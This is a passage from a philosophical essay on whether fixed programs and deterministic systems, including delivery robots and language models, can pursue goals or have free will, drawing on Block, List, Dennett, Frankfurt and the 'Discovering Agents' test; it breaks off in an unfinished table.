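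In fact, Henri Fabre's original results were mixed, and so were those that Keijzer collected from later observers:

| Observers | What the wasps did |
|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One American *Sphex* dragged her grasshopper straight in after four moves on two days, and after seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | A smaller digger wasp repeated herself up to twenty times, then stopped |
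| Walter Teschner, 1959 | Wasps of a related species repeated themselves three or four times at most |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 *Sphex* wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times, 10 broke off and dragged the prey in, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visits may also be useful. Some wasps go into the burrow head first and turn round inside so that they can pull the prey in after them. A wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn another way of turning. Brockmann thought the habit was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that gets stuck in the entrance.

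Baerends's other experiments are more impressive than the cricket test. His wasps looked after several nests at once and inspected each before bringing more caterpillars. He replaced the natural nests with plaster ones so he could change their contents. The wasps brought more or fewer caterpillars depending on what they had found, and an inspection could still affect their behaviour the next day.

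None of this settles whether the wasp's control is open-ended. A wasp that drags her cricket in on the fifth trial might have a simple mechanism that skips the inspection after four repeats, and one that repeats herself fifteen times might be flexible about almost everything else. Teschner's wasp number 91 comes closest to finding a new means, though this is a single observation. Her burrow was on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times while she turned round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, and held it back with her legs while she turned.

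Keijzer's explanation of the story's appeal also bears on the fixed-program argument. In a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving shapes that normally seemed alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. The experimenter in the *Sphex* story appears to control the wasp completely, which may be why readers stop seeing the wasp as an agent. Knowing a robot's program could have the same effect. But a response that someone can trigger may still have been selected to suit a goal. Anyone can make the map-searching robot go through door B by shutting door A, and the robot goes that way because B is then the shortest open route.

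### Block's lookup table

Testing a system's behaviour, even in a great many circumstances, may not settle the matter. Block described a machine that was meant to show that no amount of behaviour could be enough to establish that a system is intelligent. He was arguing against a conception of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this conception, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

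Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and stores every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it. After each further reply from the judge, the machine does the same with the stored conversations that match everything typed so far.

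This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are not evidence of his own brilliance.

The table would be too large to build. Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

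The same argument applies on a smaller scale to the delivery robots. Suppose someone gives the first robot a table of 1.07 billion routes, one for each combination of open and shut doors in a building with thirty doors. As long as the building and the destination stay the same, both robots would make the same trips whichever doors were open, so their behaviour has the same modal profile within that range. An experimenter could still tell them apart by moving the ward, but the programmer could then add another billion rows to the table. For any finite list of tests, there is some table that passes them all.

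Block rejects the obvious reply that any program's intelligence is its programmer's. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, he says, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if they owe it to their parents. The same distinction applies to the robots. The programmer of the map search may never have thought about the route it finds on a particular morning, whereas the programmer of the table wrote that route down.

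McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes this part of the example. If cognitive scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, software could automatically turn it into an enormous table, much as programmers already transform programs to make them run faster. No team would have thought up the table's replies. McDermott argues that anyone who attributed mental states to the original program should also attribute them to the table, so we can't simply dismiss the table as unintelligent.

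He also shows that the table would have to be more elaborate than Block supposed. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If the machine answered both at the same speed, the judge would notice, so each stored reply must also specify when to output each character.

McDermott's reply is stronger against Block's claim about intelligence than when applied to control. Suppose the hospital runs the map search once for every combination of thirty doors and stores the results. The stored routes are good because the search selected them for the delivery. But when the robot sets off on a particular morning, it looks up a row without comparing routes, and it would follow a bad row just as readily. The comparison that made B the right choice happened when the search ran. On Winning's definition, the search had open-ended control, but the robot that uses its results does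 not.

Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Block considers one possible weakness in that behaviour, which is that a stored conversation can't mention events that happened after the programmers finished. He answers that an intelligent castaway would not know the latest news either.

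The size of the table still matters in practice. If a small robot finds good routes across billions of combinations, it can't be using a complete table, because the table wouldn't fit in its memory. McDermott cites Dowe and Hájek, who proposed for this reason that the Turing test include a limit on the program's size. Block would say that adding this limit concedes his point, since it is a condition on what is inside the machine.

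### Looking for alternatives and preferences inside

If behaviour alone does not settle the question, one could look at how the system produces it. In his 2019 dissertation, Winning distinguishes selecting from choosing. His example of a mere selector is a toy, described by the philosopher Elliott Sober, that lets some balls drop into its lower compartment and holds back others. An agent can choose, meaning that it recognises alternative outcomes and picks an action because it prefers the outcome the action will lead to.

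To do this, a system has to detect whether each outcome is already the case, work out which actions are available, and predict what they would bring about. It then compares the outcomes, not the actions. Someone who picks a card at random for a conjuror has not chosen it in this sense, because she had no reason to prefer it to the others.

Winning describes a preference as "a certain kind of modification to a control system's input/output mapping", so he does not think having such a mapping prevents a system from being an agent. Agency depends on whether part of the mapping works by comparing outcomes.

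The robot with stored routes fails this test, even with a billion rows, because it looks up a route directly from the state of the doors. The map-searching robot represents each available route, calculates how far it would have to travel, and acts on the comparison. This is good evidence that it has open-ended control over its route.

The robot is not yet an agent by Winning's standard, which also requires a system to treat the same state of affairs as sometimes under its control and sometimes not. He illustrates this with a drinks can on a desk. If he moves his head, the can looks different, but he does not think he has moved it. If he wants it on the shelf, he knows he has to pick it up. He can believe that the can is in a certain position, and he can also try to put it there. The robot represents door A as open or shut, but it cannot treat "door A is open" as something it could achieve.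 If it had an arm and could plan to open the door when that saved time, it would come closer to being an agent.

This standard is stricter than the one for open-ended control, which Winning says need not involve cognition. A system might therefore have open-ended control over one process without being an agent.

Experiments designed to reveal preferences can leave doubt about how an animal chooses. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to perform one action for carbohydrate and another for protein, then let them eat their fill of one food. The rats then performed only the action that led to the other food. The philosopher Kim Sterelny pointed out that, although this looks like a comparison of outcomes, the rats might have a separate drive for each food and act on the stronger one without comparing anything.

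Looking inside also requires some idea of what to look for. The robot's programmer can point to the map and the line of code that compares lengths, but a trained neural network doesn't come with its parts labelled. Block admits that he cannot say what kind of processing is needed for intelligence. He claims only to have described a clear case that lacks it, just as someone could reject a definition of life that included paper clips without having a better one.

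### Whether the goal is a useful explanation

With Dennett's "intentional stance", one can avoid deciding what must be inside a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, summarise it as roughly the view that certain systems are most usefully understood as agents. One can predict what a system will do from its physical properties (the "physical stance"), from what its designer built it to do (the "design stance"), or from the beliefs and desires one attributes to it (the intentional stance).

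Each stance is more useful for some systems than for others. A thermostat's rule is so short that it helps little to say the thermostat wants warmth. But it is much easier to predict where the map-searching robot will go in a thirty-door building by finding the shortest open route than by tracing every step of its program. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could make this idea precise in terms of predictive or explanatory power.

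Surprisingly, the complete table passes the test. Asking for the shortest open route predicts the table's behaviour exactly as well as it predicts the search's, and is far easier than reading through a billion rows. If usefulness in prediction is enough, both robots are pursuing the delivery, and Block's machine understands the conversation. Someone could accept this, but then we could no longer use the stance to tell whether the *controller* selects its means because they are appropriate, which open-ended control requires.

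Explanatory usefulness distinguishes the two robots better than prediction does. An engineer who wants to know what will happen when the ward moves needs to know which robot she has, and she would make the wrong changes if she assumed both were comparing routes. The usefulness of the intentional stance is therefore a good reason to suspect open-ended control and to investigate how the system works.

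How useful an explanation is also depends on who uses it. An observer with unlimited computing power could easily trace every step of the search, so talk of goals wouldn't help her predict the robot's movements. It would be odd for the observer's computing power to determine whether the robot has a goal. Winning objects to relying on the intentional stance for a similar reason. He thinks an agent's behaviour should be intelligible in terms of its own reasons, and not only those an outside observer finds it helpful to attribute to it.

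### Whether the answer depends on a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues argue that all such judgements depend on an observer's "reference frame". They start from four conditions for agency that Barandiaran and others proposed in 2009: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts what it does to pursue them. For each condition, the observer has to make a commitment before judging whether a system meets it, and these four commitments form the reference frame.

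Whether a fixed program meets the condition about adapting depends on what counts as adapting. A policy that always gives the same action in the same state is adaptive if any change of output in response to a change of input counts, but not if the policy itself must change. The fixed-program argument assumes the stricter meaning, under which a response that follows from an unchanging rule cannot be an adaptation.

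Goals raise a similar problem, because one can describe even a broken thermostat as aiming at whatever temperature it produces. In machine learning, a reward of zero for everything is provably consistent with any behaviour. Researchers who try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations, to rule out trivial goals.

Where we draw the system's boundary can matter just as much. The robot with stored routes has closed-ended control on its own, but the robot and its programmer together cope very well with door C, because the programmer notices the problem and writes new rows. Block makes a related point when he compares his table with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because an intelligent person is at the other end. The table differs because the judge's questions never reach the programmers.

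Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples support a weaker conclusion, that one has to specify the system, the goal and the changes. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet at any moment a train has only one speed relative to the ground. Likewise, if we draw the boundary around the robot alone and specify the delivery as the goal, the two robots still differ. The first one can't reach the ward when door C is shut, whichever frame we choose. Abel and colleagues say that they have not yet formally proved their claim, and that it remains unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

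### Random sampling in language models

The fixed-program argument concerns deterministic programs, so a system that acts at random might seem to escape it. A language model seems to act this way. At each step, its network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software usually draws one according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

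But given the same text and settings, the network assigns the same probabilities each time. The random draw comes afterwards and does not depend on which token would best serve a goal. Block's machine also picks at random among its stored conversations, and this does not make it any more intelligent.

Suppose a language model steers a delivery robot, and door A is shut. The model gives door B a probability of 0.90, the path outside 0.04 and door A 0.06. Then someone shuts door B as well. If the model's probabilities stay the same, the robot will still take the path outside on about one attempt in 25. Given enough attempts it will reach the ward, and an observer who saw only the last one might think it had found a clever alternative. If the probability of going outside rises to 0.95, the model has responded to the change in what the delivery requires. This would be evidence of open-ended control,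 but it would take many more changes to show that the response was not another stored case.

Both versions would sample in the same way. If the software always took the most probable option, the model that adjusted would go outside every time and the one that did not would keep trying door B. Foster's test of generating actions at run time needs a similar qualification, because a program that strung corridors together at random would also produce routes nobody had listed.

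On most computers, the random numbers come from a deterministic program that starts from a number called a seed. The language model has a fixed output for every input if we count that program and its seed as part of the system, and a random output if we don't. Abel and colleagues mention this choice as an example of how an agent's boundary can vary. The choice doesn't change the robot's chance of going outside when both doors are shut.

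## Whether a deterministic agent could have done otherwise

A woman leaves home at 7.50 to catch the 8.15 train. People easily confuse two claims about her:

1. She would have acted otherwise if her circumstances or her goal had been different.
2. She could have acted otherwise in the very same circumstances, with everything up to 7.50 exactly as it was.

Determinism does not rule out the first claim, because that claim compares two different states of the world. The second claim concerns a single state, so determinism seems to make it false.

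Goal-directedness appears to need only the first claim. The counterfactuals that an explanation by a goal supports always change either the circumstances or the goal. The second claim, if true, might even be evidence against a goal. Suppose the delivery robot that searches a map took the 150-metre path outside on one morning in ten, although both doors were open and nothing about the delivery, the map or the sensors had changed. It could then do otherwise in the same circumstances, but the hospital would treat this as a fault. Similarly, if the woman might just as easily have stayed in bed with exactly the same wishes and beliefs, her wish to catch the train explains less of what she did.

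This may be too quick. The woman weighs several options before she acts, and it seems odd to weigh options if only one of them is possible. Some philosophers also think that a thing with only one possible future is not an agent. Whether they are right depends partly on what "could have done otherwise" means.

### Three readings of "can do otherwise"

The philosopher Christian List (2011), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, a paper that the journal *Noûs* published in 2014, distinguishes three readings:

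- *Conditional*: if the agent tried (or chose) to do otherwise, she would succeed.
- *Dispositional*: the agent has a disposition to do otherwise when, in appropriate circumstances, she tries to.
- *Modal*: it is possible for the agent to do otherwise.

The conditional and dispositional readings of "could have done otherwise" fit determinism easily. If a woman stays in her chair, it may still be true that she would have stood up if she had tried, and she keeps her disposition to stand while sitting.

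List thinks both readings attribute the ability too easily. Someone may have an obsession so deep that she could never try to do anything else, yet it may still be true that she would succeed if she tried. The conditional reading then implies that she can do otherwise, though most people would say she can't. Against the dispositional reading, List describes a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. The pianist keeps the general disposition but can do little about the performance that day.

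List also borrows a logical test from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose a man does not try to stand, and he can't stand if he doesn't try. Then he can't stand, but it may still be true that he would stand if he tried. So "he can stand" and "he would stand if he tried" do not mean the same thing.

These are good objections to a definition of free will, but much weaker ones to an account of goals. The woman with the obsession may check her front door forty times a night. If the light fails, she fetches a torch, and if someone moves the key, she looks for it. Her behaviour has a goal and she finds new ways to reach it, even though she could not have tried to do anything else.

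### One psychological state, two futures

List adopts the modal reading, which looks the hardest to reconcile with determinism. The usual argument against him is that free will requires more than one course of action to be possible for the agent, and that determinism allows only one. List replies that the argument runs together two kinds of possibility. Physical possibility is what the laws allow, given the complete physical state of the world. Agential possibility is what is open to an agent, given her state and surroundings as described at the level of psychology. Determinism allows only one *physically* possible future. To conclude that only one action is *agentially* possible, one needs a further premise, which List calls the linking assumption. He argues that it is false:

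1. A person's psychological state depends on the physical state of the world, in that the first can't differ unless the second does. Philosophers call this supervenience.
2. Many physical states can realise the same psychological state. Wanting a glass of water does not require one particular arrangement of atoms.
3. Some of those physical states may lead to different actions.
4. So a person's psychological state can be compatible with several actions, even though each physical state leads to only one.

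*Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description* (Menges, 2021) gives a simple version in which someone working in his office wants a drink of water.

| | Physical state at 8.00 | Psychological state at 8.00 | Physical state at 8.05 | Psychological state at 8.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | p₁ | Wants water | q₁ | Intends to get up |
| History 2 | p₂ | Wants water | q₂ | Intends to finish the paragraph first |

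The physical level is deterministic, because p₁ always leads to q₁ and p₂ always leads to q₂. Let σ be the rule that gives the psychological state for each physical state. Then

σ(p₁) = σ(p₂), but σ(q₁) ≠ σ(q₂)

List calls one history accessible from another at a given time if the two are identical up to that time. An action is possible if it happens in some accessible history. At the physical level, the two histories already differ at 8.00, so neither is accessible from the other. At the psychological level, they are the same until after 8.00, so each is accessible from the other. At that level, the man can either get up or stay where he is at 8.00.

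Critics dispute whether psychological descriptions are the right ones for asking what someone can do. Few dispute the model itself. Physicists use a similar one in statistical mechanics, where a deterministic gas behaves as if by chance when they describe it only by its temperature and pressure.

List uses them mainly because the best theories of human action do. Decision theory gives each agent a set of options, and adding or removing an option can change what the theory predicts even if nobody ever chooses it. He holds that people should believe in whatever their best sciences require, so he thinks options are as real as electrons.

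List also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" is always short for "can, in view of something". A traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but she may only be able to take the bus in view of her bank balance. List thinks that when people ask whether Brutus could have spared Caesar, they mean in view of Brutus's capacities as an agent, not in view of the whole physical history of the world.

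If a person's psychological state leaves several actions open, the one he takes might seem to be a fluke. List considers Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks that Luther could have recanted, but that standing firm was the only option he could fully endorse. Decision theory also separates possible actions from rational ones. This distinction shows why standing firm was the best choice for Luther, but not why he was likely to make it, and an explanation by a goal has to show both.

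List says he would give up the claim that people could have done otherwise if psychologists found deterministic laws at the psychological level, under which a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings left only one possible action. He thinks this unlikely, because factors such as upbringing and education have so far explained only part of the variation in what people do.

### The actual physical state

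Menges asks what we should think once we know which history was actual. Afia, the person at the desk, got up, so her desire for water must have been in state p₁, which could only lead to her getting up. Menges thinks it is then natural to say that, whatever Afia believed, there was nothing she could have done to stay in her chair. He grants that she could have stayed in List's sense, but says she could not have in another, quite ordinary sense.

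Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, makes a similar point with probabilities. His model has three possible physical starting states, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third realise the same psychological state but lead to different actions. Given that psychological state, the probabilities of the two actions are

0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 and 0.5/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.625

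Gebharter says that the agent seems to have two options only because the starting probabilities express ignorance about which of the three states is the actual one. In a deterministic world, if the actual state is given a probability of 1, one action also has a probability of 1 and the other has 0. He concludes that List has shown at most how an agent could *feel* free.

However, giving one physical state a probability of 1 removes the agent's options and also violates Gebharter's condition for multiple realisability, which requires that some psychological state leave the physical state uncertain. His final model therefore no longer contains all the assumptions he set out to test. List can also reply that a model with only one history can't represent what is possible at any level.

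Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, ask what Afia would have to do to take her second option and stay seated. If p₁ is the actual state, she would have to make p₁ lead to q₂, give q₁ and q₂ each other's pasts, or jump into a history in which p₂ had been the actual state. Nobody can do any of these. Her options might instead be the futures she can't rule out because she doesn't know her exact physical state, but then her freedom would be an illusion caused by ignorance.

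In a passage Galeazzi and Rendsvig quote, List answers that this objection "merely reasserts the already known fact" of determinism at the lower level. The psychological state does not fix what happens next, and in his view that is all that indeterminism at the psychological level means. Galeazzi and Rendsvig accept this as a statement about the model, but insist that only one of Afia's psychological futures could actually have come about. They leave open whether determinism is compatible with free will, because in their view nobody can tell until someone has worked out how the language of psychology translates into that of physics.

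In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, John Daniel Wright (2022) tests List's idea on a machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surround. The machine is deterministic, but differences too small to see determine where each atom goes. On List's account, when the red light comes on, the green light could have come on instead, because the visible state of the machine was compatible with either. Wright thinks this is the wrong description, since that particular atom was always going to go through.

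He then adds a detector that measures each atom's velocity after its release, so that scientists can predict which light will come on. After that, it makes little sense to say that the other light could still come on. List has a good answer to this version, because a reading on a screen is part of the visible surroundings, so he can agree that only one light is possible once the reading appears. He has no such answer to the version without a detector, where he has to say that the green light could have come on. The example also shows that having several possible futures at a coarse level of description is very common. It can't be what makes something an agent, since warning lights have several possible futures too.

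Wright applies the same reasoning to people. Someone in London wonders on Friday whether to visit a friend in Manchester, but stays at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of her body were always going to be in London on Saturday. She can't go to Manchester without her body, so Wright concludes that she could not have gone.

### The consequence argument

These objections resemble the consequence argument of the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. He argued that if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together entail everything a person does. Nobody has any choice about the distant past or the laws, so nobody has any choice about what they entail. List replied that this argument rests on a category mistake, because it mixes physical facts with claims about what agents can do.

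Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, rebuilds the argument to include both levels. Let Np mean that, at a given moment, the agent has no possible future in which p is false. Let P be the initial physical state of the universe, L the laws, M the rule that connects physical states to psychological ones, and A the statement that Afia gets up.

1. P, L and M together entail A. (Determinism and supervenience)
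2. NP. (The past is fixed)
3. NL. (The laws are fixed)
4. NM. (The connection between the levels is fixed)
5. Therefore NA.

The argument relies on the rule that if Np and N(p → q), then Nq. It also relies on what Birch calls a bridging principle, that a future is possible for an agent only if it is physically possible. He admits that people who believe in both free will and determinism can reject this principle, but he thinks many of them would not want to say that people can do what is physically impossible. As for the category mistake, we often talk about physical events and abilities together. Birch's example is that he can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating.

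Birch also objects, fairly, that List assumes the point in dispute. List defines what is possible for an agent so that only her *psychological* past limits it, which assumes that the physical past does not matter. Birch concludes that List has represented the compatibility of free will and determinism precisely but has not argued for it. List's case therefore rests on his claims about decision theory and the meaning of "can", not on the model.

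Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, argue that List's view has a drawback he does not mention. Philosophers who think people can do otherwise in a deterministic world have usually accepted one of two awkward claims, that a person could have acted in a way that would have required a different past, or in a way that would have required different laws. Afia could have stayed in her chair only if p₂ had been the state at 8.00, and the earlier history of the world would then have been different too. So List needs a reason for not holding the past fixed, and Cyr and Gilley don't think he gives one.

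They compare Afia to someone playing a video game. Two different states of the code can produce the same picture on the screen, but each leads to a different next scene. The player thinks she can bring about either scene. If she found out which state the code was in, she would be right to conclude that she never had a choice.

Cyr and Gilley make the same objection to Scott Sehon, who holds that an action is free to the extent that a goal explains it. They use Alfred Mele's story of Norm, whose body Martians control with rays. Whenever Norm intends to do something, the Martians make his body do it, and he notices nothing. Sehon counts Norm's actions as free. Cyr and Gilley reply that, given his intentions and the rays, Norm could not have done anything else.

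They may well be right about Norm's freedom, but the story helps to separate freedom from goals. If Norm had wanted tea instead of coffee, the Martians would have moved his hand to the teapot. His movements still depend on his goals, though by an unusual route, whether or not he could have done otherwise.

### Leaving out the agent's own preferences

In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Bondi Knowles (2025) agrees with List that free will is compatible with determinism, but thinks List holds the wrong facts fixed. The consequence argument concerns what is possible given every detail of the past and all the laws. Philosophers often call this "all-in" possibility and treat it as the only real kind, but Bondi Knowles sees no reason to. The more facts we hold fixed, the fewer things are possible, and if we held every fact fixed, only what actually happens would be possible. Nor does an agent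 have to change the past to do otherwise, because the past is already different in the worlds where she does.

Bondi Knowles accepts that we need a good reason to leave out any facts when judging what an agent could have done, and that ignorance of them is not enough. He finds a better reason in how people think about choices. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy, we first find out which flavours the van sells and then use his tastes to work out which he will pick. Preferences help to determine which option someone chooses, not which options he has. So we should hold fixed everything outside the agent's will, down to the last atom, but leave out his desires, values and intentions. An action is open to him if it is possible given the facts held fixed.

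This also makes sense of the common excuse "I had no choice, anyone would have done the same", by which people mean anyone in the same external situation. If the situation included the speaker's own desires, the excuse would be that anyone exactly like him would have done the same, which would hardly excuse him.

Unlike List's account, this one would still hold if we discovered deterministic laws of psychology. On this account, Freddy could have bought vanilla even if his tastes made it certain that he would buy chocolate. But showing that more than one outcome is possible, given what we hold fixed, is not enough to show that someone has control. Suppose a chemical reaction in outer space is equally likely to go either way. Both results are possible whatever we hold fixed about someone on Earth, but she has no control over which one happens.

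### Chess programs and interacting automata

In *Who's Afraid of Determinism?*, Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett (2002) imagine two deterministic chess programs that play each other thousands of times on one computer. A random number generator makes the games differ, but it is deterministic too, so restarting it from the same seed would produce the same games.

Suppose that program A wins nearly all of its games. The computer's initial state explains this, but it also explains every other detail of every game, so it doesn't help us understand why A is the better player. For that, we need to look at how A searches for moves and evaluates positions.

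Suppose A loses a game that castling would have saved. In an exact replay, A never castles. Taylor and Dennett call it narrow to decide whether A could have castled by considering only exact replays. They prefer a broad method that also considers situations very slightly different from the actual one. For example, a programmer might change one digit in the random number generator, or give A another tenth of a second to compute its move. If A then often castles, it is reasonable to say that it could have castled in the game it lost. If the programmer had forgotten to include castling in the program, no such change would make A castle.

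Taylor and Dennett respond to J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were. They reply that we find out whether he can hole such putts by watching him attempt many that are nearly the same, and that we would learn nothing about his ability from an exact repetition.

List finds the broad method somewhat ad hoc because it doesn't specify how different a situation can be and still count. This is a weakness in a definition, but it matters less to the programmer, who can report which digits she changed and how often the program castled. Her results support the claim that A would have acted differently in slightly different circumstances, but they don't show that it could have castled with every digit the same.

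In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave an exact definition of "can" for machines. They represented the world as a set of interacting automata, simple machines that receive signals, change state and send signals to one another. An automaton can bring about a result if some sequence of signals on its output lines would lead the rest of the system to that result, even if its own program would never send that sequence.

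Let u be the signal that a delivery robot's controller sends to its wheels, and let r(u) be where the robot ends up. Door A is open, door B is open, and door C, behind door A, is shut. Then

r(A) = stuck at door C, r(B) = the ward, r(outside) = the ward

Two of the three signals lead to the ward, so the controller can get the robot there. This is true even of the robot with stored routes, whose program guarantees that it will choose A and get stuck. This is useful to an engineer because it shows that the fault is in the program, not the building. If every door were shut and a lorry blocked the path outside, no signal would get the robot to the ward, and changing the program would not help.

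This definition closely resembles the one Bondi Knowles proposed for people more than fifty years later. McCarthy and Hayes hold everything outside the automaton fixed and leave its program unspecified. Their definition also deals with the reaction in outer space, since no signal anyone could send from Earth would bring about either result.

But "can" in this sense does not distinguish goal-directed systems from others, because it depends on how the automaton is connected to the world and not on what is inside it. Both robots can reach the ward, and a thermostat can light the furnace on the hottest day of the year. This sense also ignores whether the agent knows what to do. A burglar able to turn the dial can open any combination safe in this sense, because some sequence of turns would open it, so McCarthy and Hayes treated knowing what to do as a further part of ability.

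The definition does show how a deterministic system can sensibly weigh several options. Before each trip, the map-searching robot compares the routes that would get it to the ward. All of them are open in McCarthy and Hayes's sense, and the comparison helps determine which one it takes. The choice can be fully determined, and it should depend on the lengths of the routes, because otherwise the search would be useless.

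### Steward's open future

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that determinism is incompatible with agency itself, not only with moral responsibility. She counts many animals as agents. In her view, an agent settles things by acting. Until a dog gets up from its basket, for example, it is up to the dog whether it gets up at that moment. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled the matter, leaving nothing for the dog to settle. Steward thinks it obvious that some animals move themselves, so she concludes that determinism is false.

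Steward requires only that people could have refrained from a particular movement at the moment they made it, not that they could have acted against all their reasons. For the woman with a train to catch, it would be enough that she could, for instance, have paused on the doorstep, even if she could not have stayed in bed for no reason.

It would be surprising if a dog's behaviour showed that determinism is false, when physicists have not been able to find out whether it is. One can also question the word "settle". The woman's leaving at 7.50 settles whether she catches the train in the sense that she would have missed it if she had dawdled, and this is compatible with determinism. Steward also requires that nothing before the action had made it certain. But it is not clear why an agent would have more control over an action if her own wishes and beliefs, together with everything else before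 it, had left it uncertain.

Steward's view conflicts less than it seems to with the idea that a deterministic system can have goals. Even if physicists proved that the world was deterministic, Adams and Dickinson's rats would still have pressed the lever less once they disliked the food. Steward could accept that the rats' behaviour depended on the value of the food and deny only that the rats were agents. The disagreement would then be about whether sensitivity to goals is enough to call something an agent.

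### Frankfurt's counterexample

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to do something, and will force him to do it if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done anything else, but Black played no part in what happened, so Jones seems fully responsible.

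Critics have asked how Black could know what Jones was about to decide. If some earlier sign made the decision certain, anyone using the example is already assuming determinism, and opponents will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign did not make it certain, Jones could still have decided otherwise after showing it. Either way, the example is less decisive than it first looks.

Frankfurt kept a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. This principle does not excuse Jones, because Black's presence is not the reason he acted.

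We can construct the same kind of case with a delivery robot, without having to explain how Black reads minds. Suppose a supervisor program checks the result of the map search before the wheels turn. If the search selects any route other than the one through door A, the supervisor will replace it with A. This morning A is the shortest open route, the search selects it, and the supervisor does nothing.

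The robot could not have gone another way. Even the first claim about doing otherwise is now false of it, because if door A had been shut, the supervisor would still have driven it to A. Yet the robot went through A this morning because A was the best way to the ward. This explanation is true because the search would have selected B if A had been shut. So goal-directedness does need the first claim, but the claim has to be about the process that selects the action, not about what the whole machine would do.

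### Whether an AI system could have free will

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List extends his account to machines. He argues that we should not look for indeterministic algorithms, unpredictable behaviour or some mysterious extra property. We should ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard the system as meeting three conditions:

1. *Intentional agency*: it has goals and something like beliefs, and acts on them.
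2. *Alternative possibilities*: it can choose between more than one course of action.
3. *Control*: its own intentions bring about what it does.

If the best explanation of its behaviour requires all three, List thinks it has free will in a practical and useful sense. The first condition draws on Dennett's intentional stance and, like the stance, the account relies on what is useful to an observer.

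On that basis, a thermostat fails the first condition, and the map-searching robot comes much closer. The robot also seems to meet the third condition, because changing its destination changes its route.

The second condition gives an awkward result. According to List's earlier paper, an agent has alternatives only if her psychological state leaves more than one action open. We can describe the robot at that level by its destination and the information about routes from its map and sensors. If it always takes the shortest open route, it has alternatives only when two routes tie for shortest. A worse robot that sometimes took a longer route, depending on a number in its memory that this description leaves out, would have alternatives even without a tie.

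List could reply that an engineer who explains the robot's choice has to mention the routes it rejected, and that this is enough to make them real options. This fits his appeal to decision theory, but it moves him towards the view of Bondi Knowles and of McCarthy and Hayes that an agent's options are whatever its surroundings leave open, and away from the claim that an agent's own psychology must leave her next action unsettled.

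A language model that draws its words at random easily meets the second condition in either way, because the same conversation can lead to many different replies. A model that produced nonsense would meet it just as easily. Whether a language model has free will in List's sense therefore depends almost entirely on the other two conditions, that it has goals and that those goals control what it does.

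## Testing whether an artificial system pursues a goal

Developers train a language model on examples instead of writing the rules it follows, so they cannot simply read its program to find out whether it compares outcomes. Researchers have therefore looked for tests of goal-directedness that work on any system, even one whose program nobody understands.

Two formal tests start from Dennett's idea that an agent is a system "moved by reasons". One is based on what the system would do if its actions had different effects. The other measures how well a supposed goal predicts what the system does now.

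### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would charge a different price if it knew that its customers cared more about price.

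Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

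If the mouse heads left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter can change p or q, give the mouse time to learn about the change, and see whether it heads the other way.

| Chance of going the chosen way (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
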